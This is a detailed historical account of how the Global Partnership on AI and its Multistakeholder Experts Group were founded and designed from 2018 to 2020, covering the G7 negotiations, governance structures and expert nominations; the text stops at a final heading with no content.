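# The Founding and Design of the Global Partnership on AI's Multistakeholder Experts Group in 2020

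## From a proposed international panel on AI to the Global Partnership, 2018 to 2020

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 to guide the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG), made up of specialists from science, industry, civil society and elsewhere, was meant to advise the member governments. Diplomats use "multistakeholder" to describe arrangements in which companies, academics and civil society organizations take part alongside states. Canada and France worked on the project for two years before the launch, at first under the name International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), and much of the 2020 design dates from those years.

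The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year under a rotating presidency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had 36 member countries in 2019, is a Paris-based body that researches economic policy and drafts common standards for governments.

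### The study group and the mandate of 2018

The G7 had taken up AI before Canada and France made their proposal. Its technology ministers raised the international governance of AI at Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). G7 leaders first discussed AI at their 2017 summit in Taormina, according to Byrd's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020). Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, so two governments with their own AI ambitions set the agenda in consecutive years. Canada had put $125 million into a national AI strategy, and in March 2018 French President Emmanuel Macron had promised €1.5 billion in public money through 2022.

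Canada and France made their proposal on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the two research ministers, Navdeep Bains for Canada and Frédérique Vidal for France, called for "an international study group" on AI that would become a global point of reference for research results and good practice. It would bring together government experts and recognized experts from science, industry and civil society, and "must be able to work independently" in analysing the technology and the consequences of its use. A "small permanent structure" would support it. The ministers left its scope and governance to a task force, which was to report by the end of the year and share its results within the G7.

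By December 2018, the study group had become a panel. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, Bains and Mounir Mahjoubi, then France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced the IPAI's mandate at a G7 conference on AI in Montréal. Under the text the Prime Minister published, the panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members" and set up working groups or similar mechanisms, partly to share information. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD, the United Nations and national governments, look for gaps in it, and help coordinate these efforts.

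Under its broad mandate, the panel was to consider AI from six perspectives, including scientific advances, economic transformation, human rights and geopolitics. Canada and France also listed eight possible themes "for illustrative purposes". Some of these, such as the future of work, responsible AI and several questions about data, were still recognizable at the 2020 launch, but "Governance, Laws and Justice" was not. One of the four themes of 2020, "innovation and commercialization", has no close equivalent on the 2018 list, where the nearest item is "Acceptance and Adoption of AI". The wording about the experts also changed slightly during 2018. In June the two governments had asked for a group able to work independently, but in December they promised members a panel that would report when asked, and the mandate does not include the word "independently".

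### The draft declaration of May 2019

France took the project to the G7's digital ministers, who met in Paris on 15 May 2019 with guests from Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, the participants discussed the panel's objectives and how to achieve them. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest. That list omits the United States, which attended, as well as Australia, which became a founder a year later, and Chile, which did not. The French presidency planned to continue the discussion among the leaders' "sherpas", the officials who prepare G7 summits, until the leaders met in Biarritz in August.

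The next day Bains and Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, published a draft for discussion, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Governments that joined would commit to taking part in the panel's work under its Terms of Reference and to ten shared values. These included human rights, diversity, transparency, closing digital divides, international scientific collaboration, and the protection of democratic institutions (a heading that included the free market). The drafters conceded that some of the values might conflict and left participants to set priorities. They also provided for a review of the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of launch.

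The draft created no body with power over governments or companies. The practical details were in the accompanying announcement, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), where Bains and O outlined a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups on particular topics. They also planned an annual conference of international AI experts called the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary". The experts group therefore had its 2020 name more than a year before it had any members, and before its parent organization had settled on a name. The two ministers expected a formal launch at Biarritz.

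### Biarritz and the change of name

On 26 August 2019 the G7 leaders, together with those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, adopted the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), but they did not launch the partnership there. They gave it half a sentence, "We acknowledge in that regard the Global Partnership on AI", which described it as a proposal of Canada and France and also mentioned "other related initiatives". The French version, the G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019), uses "prenons note" ("take note"), which governments can use to register something without endorsing it. The leaders were warmer about the OECD, welcoming its willingness to support their work on AI. Byrd credits Trudeau and Macron with having established GPAI that day, but the text the leaders adopted does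 not state that it had been established.

The new name, the Global Partnership on AI, was public by 26 August 2019, and the negotiators probably settled on it during that summer. Bains and O were still using "International Panel" on 16 May. The Prime Minister of Canada also referred to the IPAI in an account of talks that Trudeau and Macron held at some point before the summit. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) used the old name as late as 22 August, though that shows only what outsiders knew. On 26 August the new name appeared in both the Biarritz Strategy and the summit release of the Prime Minister of Canada, who spoke of a "new Global Partnership on AI". Canada and Quebec used it again on 6 September when they announced a centre in Montréal to support the work, in Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec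 annoncent la création* (2019).

It is less certain why Canada and France changed the name. Neither the Biarritz Strategy nor Trudeau's release contains an explanation. Five years later, Brookings attributed the change to the Trump administration's wish to avoid any association with the United Nations' climate panel, on which Canada and France had modelled the IPAI. Brookings also presents the new name as a result of American membership in 2020. That cannot be right, because the name was in official use nine months before the United States joined. The same article dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early, so its chronology deserves some caution. The motive could still be correct. American officials took part in the G7 talks in which the French presidency planned to discuss the panel before Biarritz, and Canada and France may have dropped the word "panel" then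 to win them over, though no document from 2019 confirms this.

The change went further in French than in English. The French government's version of the May draft, the *Déclaration du groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, had called the whole initiative an "international group of experts". After August it was a *partenariat* (partnership), and the experts were one part of it.

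### The Paris forum and Japan's hesitation

Experts first met to discuss the project at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, which France held in Paris at the end of October 2019. According to the timeline in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, they came from public bodies, companies, universities and civil society, and discussed which subjects GPAI might take up first. GPAI did not yet exist, so they attended as conference guests rather than appointed members. At the forum, Macron announced the supporting offices: a centre of expertise in Montréal, another in Paris under Inria, the French national institute for computer science research, and a secretariat at the OECD.

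The plan was fairly detailed by then. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019), published on 19 November, describes a ruling council with government ministers, a steering committee, a plenary of experts and the same four working groups that GPAI announced the following June. But the talks had so far involved mainly French and Canadian officials. Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist active in the planning, hoped for a general understanding by the end of the year and said the list of working groups could change as other countries joined.

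Japan was one of the countries they still had to bring in. It had expressed interest in May, and G20 leaders had endorsed a set of AI principles under its presidency in 2019. Yet Koichi Akaishi, the Japanese vice minister for innovation policy, told Science|Business that his government was not taking part in the negotiations. "Not yet," he said, "Because the [GPAI] idea is not so clear for us at the moment." He pointed to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as another possible home for such work, since its members come from all over the world. An "expression of interest" had evidently committed countries to little. About two months later, a Canadian spokesman said that every G7 member except the United States was attending regular meetings on the project, which would mean Japan had joined them by then.

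### The American objections

The fullest contemporary account of the American position is WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, from around January 2020, when the United States was the only G7 member still refusing to join. "Our concerns are that the group could be too heavy-handed," Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED. She thought it unethical to suppress the development of AI to the point where people no longer wanted to use it. She also argued that GPAI would repeat the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts advising its members and a set of principles endorsed by more than 40 countries, including the United States.

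Cédric O had raised the matter in Washington a month earlier with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. He said he had some sympathy with the worry about American companies, but warned that without coordination, harmful uses of AI, such as China's use of facial recognition, could spread. To keep a Chinese model out of western countries, he said, "you need to set up some rules that must be common." In response to the concern about duplication, France and Canada said the OECD would partly support GPAI, which they were designing to complement the OECD's programmes. Hans Parmar, a spokesman for the Canadian industry department, said the other six G7 members and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and aimed to launch in "early 2020".

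The plans gave little support to Parker's fear of heavy-handedness. As WIRED pointed out, GPAI's advice would not bind governments, and GPAI would have no means of regulating companies. This also weakens O's case, since a body that could only advise could not set common rules, and his talk of rules is unlikely to have reassured an administration that feared them. The complaint about duplication had more substance. The OECD had adopted its Recommendation on AI in the same month that Canada and France published their draft declaration, and the two texts covered much of the same ground. France and Canada also had a practical answer to this complaint, which was to place the secretariat inside the OECD so that both efforts would at least be in the same organization.

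### The American reversal

The United States, which held the G7 presidency in 2020, announced in late May that it would join. South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reports that Kratsios acknowledged the Trump administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements but considered this one important as a check on China's approach to AI. In an Associated Press interview reproduced in Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, he accused China of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties and said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations.

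*Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy*, a White House op-ed published in the Wall Street Journal on 27 May 2020, applied the argument to the pandemic. It described AI tools that were helping American doctors and researchers fight the coronavirus, and contrasted them with reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to find and punish critics of its response.

None of these reasons resolves Parker's objections. They are close to what O had told WIRED a few months earlier, except that O had wanted common rules and Kratsios spoke of shared democratic values. Brookings adds that the United States wanted to shape GPAI from the inside, a motive Washington had less reason to publicize. According to Brookings, the United States supported the OECD as host and suggested the OECD's 2019 principles as GPAI's foundation. Macron had announced seven months before that the OECD would host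 the secretariat, so if this was a concession to the Americans, Canada and France offered it early. The documents better support the claim about the principles. The ten values in the May 2019 draft do not appear in the June 2020 founding statement, which refers to the OECD Recommendation instead.

### The agreement of 28 May and the founding of 15 June 2020

On 28 May 2020, at a meeting on COVID-19 hosted by the White House, the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to launch GPAI. Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020) lists the five main aims of their declaration. Four concerned shared research priorities, open research data, high-performance computing and broadband, and the fifth was to advance GPAI. According to a summary by the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the ministers intended to launch it with an initial focus on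 the pandemic. Their agreement removed the last political obstacle within the G7 but did not found the organization. Some accounts nevertheless date the launch to that day. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported three days later that GPAI had "formally launched on 28 May" with the G7 countries as its first members.

Fifteen members founded GPAI on 15 June with the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. The founders included everyone who had expressed interest in Paris in May 2019, but not Chile or South Africa, whose leaders had endorsed the Biarritz Strategy.

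The founders promised to support AI that respects human rights, basic freedoms and the democratic values they had in common, and for the detail of these they pointed to the OECD's Recommendation. Experts from industry, civil society, governments and academia would collaborate in four Working Groups:

- responsible AI
- data governance
- the future of work
- innovation and commercialization

In the short term, the experts would also investigate how AI could help countries respond to and recover from COVID-19. The plans of 2018 and 2019 had included nothing like it. The two Centres of Expertise would give the Working Groups administrative and research support, with Montréal supporting the groups on responsible AI and data governance and Paris supporting the other two. The Centres would also plan the experts' annual plenary, and Canada would host the first in December 2020.

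In two footnotes to their statement, the founders recorded that the European Union's formal accession was still in progress and that the process of setting up the Secretariat at the OECD was "in its final stages". The Montréal centre opened on the day of the launch, according to *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, an announcement on the site of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. The centre had C$15 million in funding over five years, with C$10 million from the federal government and the rest from Quebec, by Byrd's figures. The other fourteen members' contributions were still unknown, Science|Business reported that week, and the founders had not finished the list of experts.

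## What the experts group was for and how it answered to governments

### From an annual conference to a community of experts

Canada and France had the name "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" by May 2019, but its meaning changed over the next two years. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated draft fact sheet apparently from the same round of planning, describes the Plenary in two ways on one page. It is an annual conference in the text, but in the diagram it "implements the work plan of IPAI" and meets once a year to produce a report. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because people who meet once a year cannot carry out a work plan between meetings. The drafters also drew three Working Groups, with governance, innovation and development as sample themes, but did not explain what they would do.

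In their joint statement of June 2020, the founders used "Plenary" for an event that the Centres of Expertise would plan and Canada would host. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, published that week, instead lists the Plenary as one of three committees overseeing the Working Groups. The organization chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), a slide presentation from November, shows it as a separate body. A year later, GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) described it as "the community of all GPAI experts", with 100 to 150 people who elected a chair every year and met at least annually. In 2022 GPAI removed "Plenary" from the group's name and kept the word for the meeting.

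The broad definition fits the experts group better in 2021 than in 2020. In their first months, the experts worked mainly inside their own Working Groups. The groups' co-chairs met on 16 October and 27 November to compare progress, but the full group of experts did not meet until December.

### Who decided what

Searches for GPAI's original 2020 Terms of Reference find only a later version, *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. The evidence for 2020 is the November chart, which shows the bodies but not their powers, and a few statements from around the first summit. The more detailed rules come from the November 2021 FAQ and the 2022 revision, so some of them may not have applied at the start.

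The GPAI Council, a ministerial body, was at the top. It set GPAI's strategic direction and took all major decisions, including those on membership and participation, according to a UNESCO account of the Council's first meeting on 4 December 2020, reprinted in India Education Diary as *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. According to GPAI's 2021 FAQ, the Council and the Steering Committee directed the Working Groups' topics, with input from the experts. Under the 2022 rules, the experts proposed themes for the following year, and the government next in line to chair the Council used them to draft its own proposal. Officials from all the members discussed that draft in the Executive Council, the Council's working-level format, and ministers approved the result.

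The Steering Committee turned the Council's direction into work plans and, in 2021, set up the Working Groups. It had five seats for governments and six for non-government experts, as Macron (2020) had said at the first summit in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*. The experts thus had a majority of one on the committee that planned their work, although the Council could overrule the committee. The 2022 GPAI revision ended that majority by giving each side six seats, and it required two-thirds of the votes for a contested decision. From then on, the Working Groups proposed projects, the Steering Committee combined them into a Work Plan after consulting the groups about any changes, and the Executive Council approved the plan.

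Volunteers in the Working Groups did the experts group's work, and in 2021 GPAI expected each to give about six to eight hours a month. The Centres of Expertise in Montréal and Paris organized the groups' meetings and helped with their projects, while the Secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee. The 2022 rules kept the Secretariat out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. This division was less strict for the OECD as a whole, which was a permanent observer in GPAI's governing bodies and also supplied experts. One OECD official, Alan Paic, was a full member of the pandemic subgroup in 2020, and another, Karine Perset, was an observer in the Responsible AI group.

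Finished reports went to the Council. At the Paris summit in November 2021, the chair of the MEG presented the experts' report to President Macron, according to *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, a page on the OECD's AI website. Under the 2022 rules, the MEG reviewed the Working Groups' outputs before the Council received them. Ministers would then "welcome and discuss" them and, "when appropriate", issue public statements or recommendations based on them. Ministers did not have to reply in writing, act on the experts' recommendations, or explain why they set any aside.

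An earlier plan, set out in the French government's fact sheet, went slightly further by having participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. That promise was weak, with no deadline or way to check whether a country had kept it, but the founders did not repeat even this much in June 2020, so the experts could only try to persuade governments. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of November 2022, the group's chair wrote that it was "vital that Members translate the research herein into practical action".

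### The Responsible AI group's first project

The Working Groups began before most of this structure existed. The Council first met in December 2020, so the experts worked for about five months without the body that was supposed to direct them. A Task Force did part of the Council's work in the meantime, and Macron thanked its members for having "worked all year to set up our organization".

Canada and France themselves invited the two co-chairs of the Responsible AI group, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of Mila, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University. The two recalled the invitation that September in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*. At their first online meeting, on 31 July, the group's members agreed on their own mandate, which was to promote the responsible development, use and governance of human-centred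 AI in line with the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) gives the detailed chronology.

On 25 August they chose a project. They wanted to find gaps that the group could fill without duplicating national and international efforts already under way, so they decided to survey the field. The study had three parts:

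- a catalogue of existing projects to promote responsible AI, including tools for detecting bias and for auditing AI systems
- an analysis of the promising ones that could benefit from international cooperation
- recommendations for new initiatives and how to carry them out

With the December summit little more than three months away, the members decided to hire a contractor. Bengio and Chatila published the call for proposals with a deadline of 20 September, and nine bids arrived. Nine volunteers from the group evaluated the bids in two rounds. They called themselves a steering committee, but were separate from GPAI's Steering Committee. On 28 September they selected The Future Society, an AI policy think tank.

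That left The Future Society exactly eight weeks. It presented a draft to the whole group on 27 October and held three discussion sessions in different time zones on 4 and 5 November. The volunteers and The Future Society debated the final recommendations, and the finished report reached the Montréal centre on 23 November. The report covered 30 initiatives, which The Future Society assessed for effectiveness, fit with the OECD's principles and the UN goals, and potential to work in other regions and sectors. From these it derived nine recommendations in four areas.

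The GPAI report singles out three of those areas and recommends that the Working Group itself act on each, by creating committees on pressing problems, creating another on governance, and spreading good practice on diversity and inclusion. The Future Society had identified a need for better training of policymakers and for "feedback loops between governments and other actors", but the group responded with the governance committee. The recommendations in The Future Society's *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem* (2020) were also meant to steer the group's future agenda. These recommendations were a modest first product for a body created to advise governments. They were mostly about what the experts should do next, though perhaps one could not expect more from a new group of volunteers in four months.

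On 8 November, before the text was final, the co-chairs asked members whether they would join any of five possible committees, on drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, the governance of social media, and governance more generally. These became the priorities for the first half of 2021, although the executive summary of GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020) promises only "as many as five".

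The list got shorter once the governing bodies were running. The group gave priority to two projects and shared a third, on drug discovery, with the pandemic subgroup, after what GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* of 2021 calls "ideation and engagement" with the Steering Committee and Council. GPAI's *Responsible AI* lists two topical reports by the group from 2021, on climate change and social media. Education had dropped out of the published work. Thirty people with a few hours a month would have struggled to run five committees, so a government need not have objected to it. Still, the experts had drawn up their first programme largely by themselves, and they settled the second only after governments had given their views.

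The pandemic subgroup had less freedom from the beginning because the Task Force chose its topic. In July 2020, the Task Force invited the Responsible AI group to form the subgroup. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the subgroup also hired The Future Society, this time from among five bidders, and then asked its members to rate the resulting recommendations from 1 to 5 in an online survey. Thirteen of the 21 members had answered by 27 November. The subgroup used their answers to choose three priorities: a global framework for governing health data, public acceptance of tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief.

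### How independent were the experts?

Members of the Responsible AI group came from a government's list or were recommended by an international institution, but the GPAI report says they "act with full independence" once they join. This claim is best supported for what the experts wrote. The report's timeline includes no government review of the text before the summit. Its opening disclaimer says the contents reflect the "personal opinions of GPAI experts", which might differ from the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or GPAI's members. The pandemic subgroup's report has the same disclaimer.

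Later rules formalized this practice. According to the 2021 FAQ, experts took part as individuals and did not represent a country or organization. When GPAI revised its rules in 2022, it made the Working Groups' experts solely responsible for their outputs. They had to send drafts to the Steering Committee and Executive Council for comments, but only the experts leading a project had to approve the final version.

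A disclaimer also protects governments. If an expert published a finding that embarrassed a member state, the state could correctly reply that it was one person's opinion. The experts' freedom to write therefore came with less official weight.

The experts had much less control over the agenda. The Council made the final decisions on themes and on who took part, and governments chose most of the experts. Under the 2022 rules, GPAI would not work on national defence and would concentrate on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". The Executive Council could also exclude an expert it judged to have acted against the shared values or to have a conflict of interest.

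The experts' work also depended on government money. Members paid for the Secretariat, and Canada and Quebec paid for the Montréal centre. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021) describes the federal share as support for the centre's activities "and those of GPAI". The experts paid their own travel costs in 2021, though they could ask their country or employer for help, which favours people with rich employers. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, from early 2021, raises a similar problem with multistakeholder bodies in general, whose participants do not all have "equal resources or motivation". By 2022 a single member could block any collaboration that involved outside funds or other significant support, although ordinary Council decisions needed only a two-thirds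 majority.

"Full independence" is therefore too strong a description. The experts controlled their answers to questions that governments mostly set. In 2020 the experts also had some say over the questions, since the Responsible AI group wrote its own mandate and chose its own project, but this was because the Council arrived late, and no known rule guaranteed it. Brookings valued the structure for bringing people from outside government into the work, and also classed GPAI among the processes that can serve as "adjuncts to governmental policymaking". Both judgements fit this arrangement, which was noticeably less independent than the study group that Canada and France had proposed in June 2018.

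### What GPAI took from the climate panel

Canada and France had announced the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Through the IPCC, scientists have assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Its influence is clearest in the 2021 FAQ, where GPAI promises a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent" assessment of the scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence about AI's impacts, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation". This is very close to the IPCC's statement of its own role. The last phrase makes more sense for the IPCC, since mitigation in climate policy means cutting emissions and adaptation means adjusting to a warmer world, and neither has an obvious counterpart in AI.

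GPAI also kept much of the IPCC's outward form. Governments are members of both organizations, and unpaid experts do the work in thematic groups. An existing international organization houses the secretariat (for the IPCC, the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva), and individual governments pay for offices that support the working groups.

GPAI's work differed from the IPCC's. IPCC authors do no new research for their reports but assess the published literature over a cycle of several years, and other experts and governments review their drafts. GPAI's founders wanted "applied activities" and practical projects, with results every year. The Responsible AI group's survey was the nearest thing to an assessment in GPAI's 2020 programme, but it took eight weeks and examined other people's initiatives rather than the state of the evidence, as an IPCC report would have done. GPAI's experts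 were also free to recommend policies, which the IPCC avoids.

GPAI also dropped the IPCC's approval procedure, and this probably mattered most for the experts' standing. Government delegates to the IPCC approve the summary of each major report line by line, with the scientists present. This is slow and lets governments soften the text, but they cannot easily disown it afterwards. GPAI reports needed no such approval, so the experts could finish one in weeks and write what they thought, but no government had accepted its contents. GPAI also used the term "plenary" for the experts' meeting, whereas in the IPCC it is the meeting where governments make decisions. GPAI's governments made theirs in a separate Council.

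GPAI's membership was also narrower than that of the IPCC, to which almost every country belongs. GPAI began with fifteen members. As of the 2021 FAQ, any country that endorsed its shared values could apply, subject to a two-thirds vote of the Council. A smaller, more like-minded group could reach agreement sooner, but its experts could not claim to advise all the world's governments.

### The merger of 2024

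At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI and the OECD announced that they would combine their work on AI in an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name. In its record of that December's Council meeting, GPAI (2025) reports that the merger had brought the two organizations' experts into a "single, broad and inclusive multi-stakeholder expert community". The partnership now had 44 members and a third support centre, in Tokyo.

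Planning had also moved to the Secretariat, which told ministers at that meeting that it was developing the Work Plan for 2025 and outlined the proposed projects. In the early design, the Steering Committee was responsible for this planning, and non-government experts held six of its eleven seats. As late as 2022, the rules had barred the Secretariat from the substance of the experts' work. Before the launch, Lynne Parker had complained that GPAI would duplicate the OECD's network of experts. That complaint mostly no longer applied, because the two networks had merged.

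The Montréal centre continued to bring experts and governments together after the merger. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) lists support for GPAI's transition among the centre's activities. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the fourth in a series of meetings, a two-day event in May 2026 with 75 government representatives and experts.

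## How the first experts were nominated and selected

Only a member government, the European Union or an international organization could nominate someone to GPAI's experts group in 2020, and individuals could not apply. The French government's draft fact sheet for the earlier panel had promised that participation would be "both multistakeholder and multidisciplinary", but it did not specify who would choose the participants. By the launch in June 2020, the founders had decided that they would mostly make that choice themselves.

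### The route through governments

According to an early GPAI web page about expert participation, members nominated individuals to a Working Group for a renewable term of one to two years. The experts joined in a personal capacity and volunteered a few hours a month.

Governments nominated the first experts to particular Working Groups, so they chose each expert's subject as well as the expert. By late 2021, governments were nominating people to the experts group as a whole, and nominees were assigned to a Working Group afterwards. No known document from 2020 mentions a central check on nominees. The Council, which might have carried out such a check, did not meet until December.

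Co-chairs could bring in people from outside the governments' lists only by inviting them to meetings as observers, who could present their views but were not members. The Responsible AI group had three observers, according to the list that Bengio and Chatila published, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Other specialists could contact one of the Centres of Expertise, but this did not entitle them to a place.

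### The choice of co-chairs

Governments also chose leaders for at least two of the four Working Groups. Canada and France invited Bengio and Chatila to lead the Responsible AI group, and the British government asked Jeni Tennison to co-chair the data governance group. Tennison, then vice president of the Open Data Institute, a British organization that promotes trustworthy use of data, recalled the request in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance*. Her co-chair was Maja Bogataj Jančič, the founder and head of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia. The Slovenian government probably proposed her, but Tennison's article does not cover this.

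The founders had probably divided the co-chair posts among themselves before they approached anyone, since a government could only offer a post it controlled. Canada and France, which had led the project from the start, each had a co-chair in the Responsible AI group. There is no sign that the members of either group voted for their co-chairs. They gained that right only under the 2022 rules, which let any expert in a Working Group stand for co-chair and had the group elect its co-chairs by simple majority for one-year terms.

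### How different capitals chose

Australia named its experts when it joined. Sadler's *Australia joins global AI partnership* lists five academics: Genevieve Bell, Enrico Coiera, Elanor Huntington, Toby Walsh and Paul Dalby. Bell soon appeared on the Responsible AI group's list and Dalby on the Data Governance group's. Karen Andrews, the industry minister, said that membership would let Australia "showcase our key achievements in AI", but the press reports do not explain how her government chose the five. Startup Daily's *Australia has joined a global body setting the rules on artificial intelligence* said they would "represent Australia", but under GPAI's rules they represented only themselves, even though the government had nominated them.

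In the United States, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the experts. Howie Choset, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of "a handful of U.S. experts" it approached, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute. Germany nominated nine people, including Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology. She had started her post in Berlin only six months earlier, she said in the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson joins global initiative as expert on responsible use of AI*. Slovenia also had nine, according to its government's *Slovenia among the countries establishing the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published the day after the launch.

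Nominees did not have to work in the country or region that nominated them. The European Commission chose Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Marta Kwiatkowska invited to join Responsible AI Working Group of the GPAI*. The United Kingdom had left the European Union by then and was a GPAI member with its own nominations. In 2021, Spain, which had joined after the first Council meeting, nominated Manuel Cebrian, who led a research group in Germany, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Manuel Cebrian appointed to "Future of Work" working group* (2021).

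For some experts, the nominator is unknown. Virginia Dignum, for example, worked at Umeå University in Sweden, which was not a GPAI member in its own right. The university's report of her appointment, *Virginia Dignum joins the Global Partnership on AI* (Hansson, 2020), does not name a nominator. The European Commission is the most likely nominator, since Sweden belongs to the European Union.

These accounts all describe invitations, nominations or appointments, and none mentions an open call or published criteria. Another government may have held an open call, but ministries seem mostly to have approached people they already knew about.

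### The Data Governance group's list

The membership list that Tennison published around August 2020 is the best evidence for how governments shared out the places. It has 26 members and one observer, from the OECD. A label in brackets, usually a country, follows each member's name and employer.

| Experts per label | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Mexico, Singapore, Slovenia, United Kingdom, United States | 20 |
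| Two | UNESCO, combined with Ghana for one expert and South Africa for the other | 2 |
| One | Australia, European Union, Japan, New Zealand | 4 |
| None | South Korea | 0 |

The labels seem to show who nominated each expert. This is an inference, because for most people on the list they could just as well show where the person worked. That explanation fits Christiane Wendehorst less well. She was a law professor in Vienna, but her label is "EU", and Austria was not among the founders. University of Vienna's *Launch of the GPAI Working Group on Data Governance* (2020) mentions only that she "was invited". The UNESCO labels also make little sense as places of work, since the two women who have them worked for African research and advocacy organizations.

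The norm of two people per member is also an inference, though several other numbers fit it. Germany also had two nominees in the Responsible AI group, Bryson and Matthias Spielkamp. Germany and Slovenia each had nine people in total, which would be two for each of the four Working Groups and one for the pandemic subgroup. Australia had five, which would be one for each group and one for the subgroup. Bengio and Chatila wrote that their group had 32 experts, which would match two from each of the fifteen members and two from UNESCO, although they listed only 30 by name.

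If there was such a norm, members did not always follow it. Japan and New Zealand had one expert each on the data governance list, but the Responsible AI group had two from Chuo University in Tokyo and two from New Zealand universities. South Korea had no one on the data governance list but had Alice Oh in the Responsible AI group. Some nominations may have been late. Tennison gave the size of the Data Governance group as 30, four more than the list names, but the extra people do not seem to have stayed, if they ever joined. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2025), which must be older than its date because it describes 2021 as in the future, lists 27 experts, including two observers. The group hoped to become more diverse as new countries joined and sent experts.

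Two people on the list worked for public agencies: Yeong Zee Kin at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the sector, and Paola Villarreal at Mexico's National Council for Science and Technology. GPAI allowed this, and its founders had always included governments as a source of experts. But it is hard to see how officials could give a purely personal opinion on a question where their own agency had a policy.

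### UNESCO's two experts

Ghana and South Africa were not GPAI members, so they could not nominate experts. The UNESCO label probably means that UNESCO recommended Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub and Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa. That would fit the Responsible AI group's 2020 report, which mentions recommendations by international institutions as a second route into the group. Without that route, a member government would have had to give one of its own places to an African expert.

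UNESCO had no formal position in GPAI when Tennison published the list. It became an observer on the Council and the Steering Committee that December. At the Council's first meeting, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos offered to help bring in African countries as members, according to India Education Diary. The group had two African experts before any African country had joined GPAI.

Two people out of 26 could not make the group globally representative, but Gillwald had a large influence on its work. She and her colleagues wrote a concept note on "data justice", which concerns how fairly people are represented and treated through the data others hold about them. Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins the global partnership on artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the group adopted data justice as one of two themes for its research over several years. The other was data trusts, in which a trustee manages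 data on behalf of other people. Gillwald led the data justice work with Dewey Murdick, an American member, and they planned to recruit advisers from the Global South and from marginalized communities. The same article dates her invitation to early 2021, which must be a mistake or refer to a renewal, since she was on the list the previous summer.

### Arguments for and against government nomination

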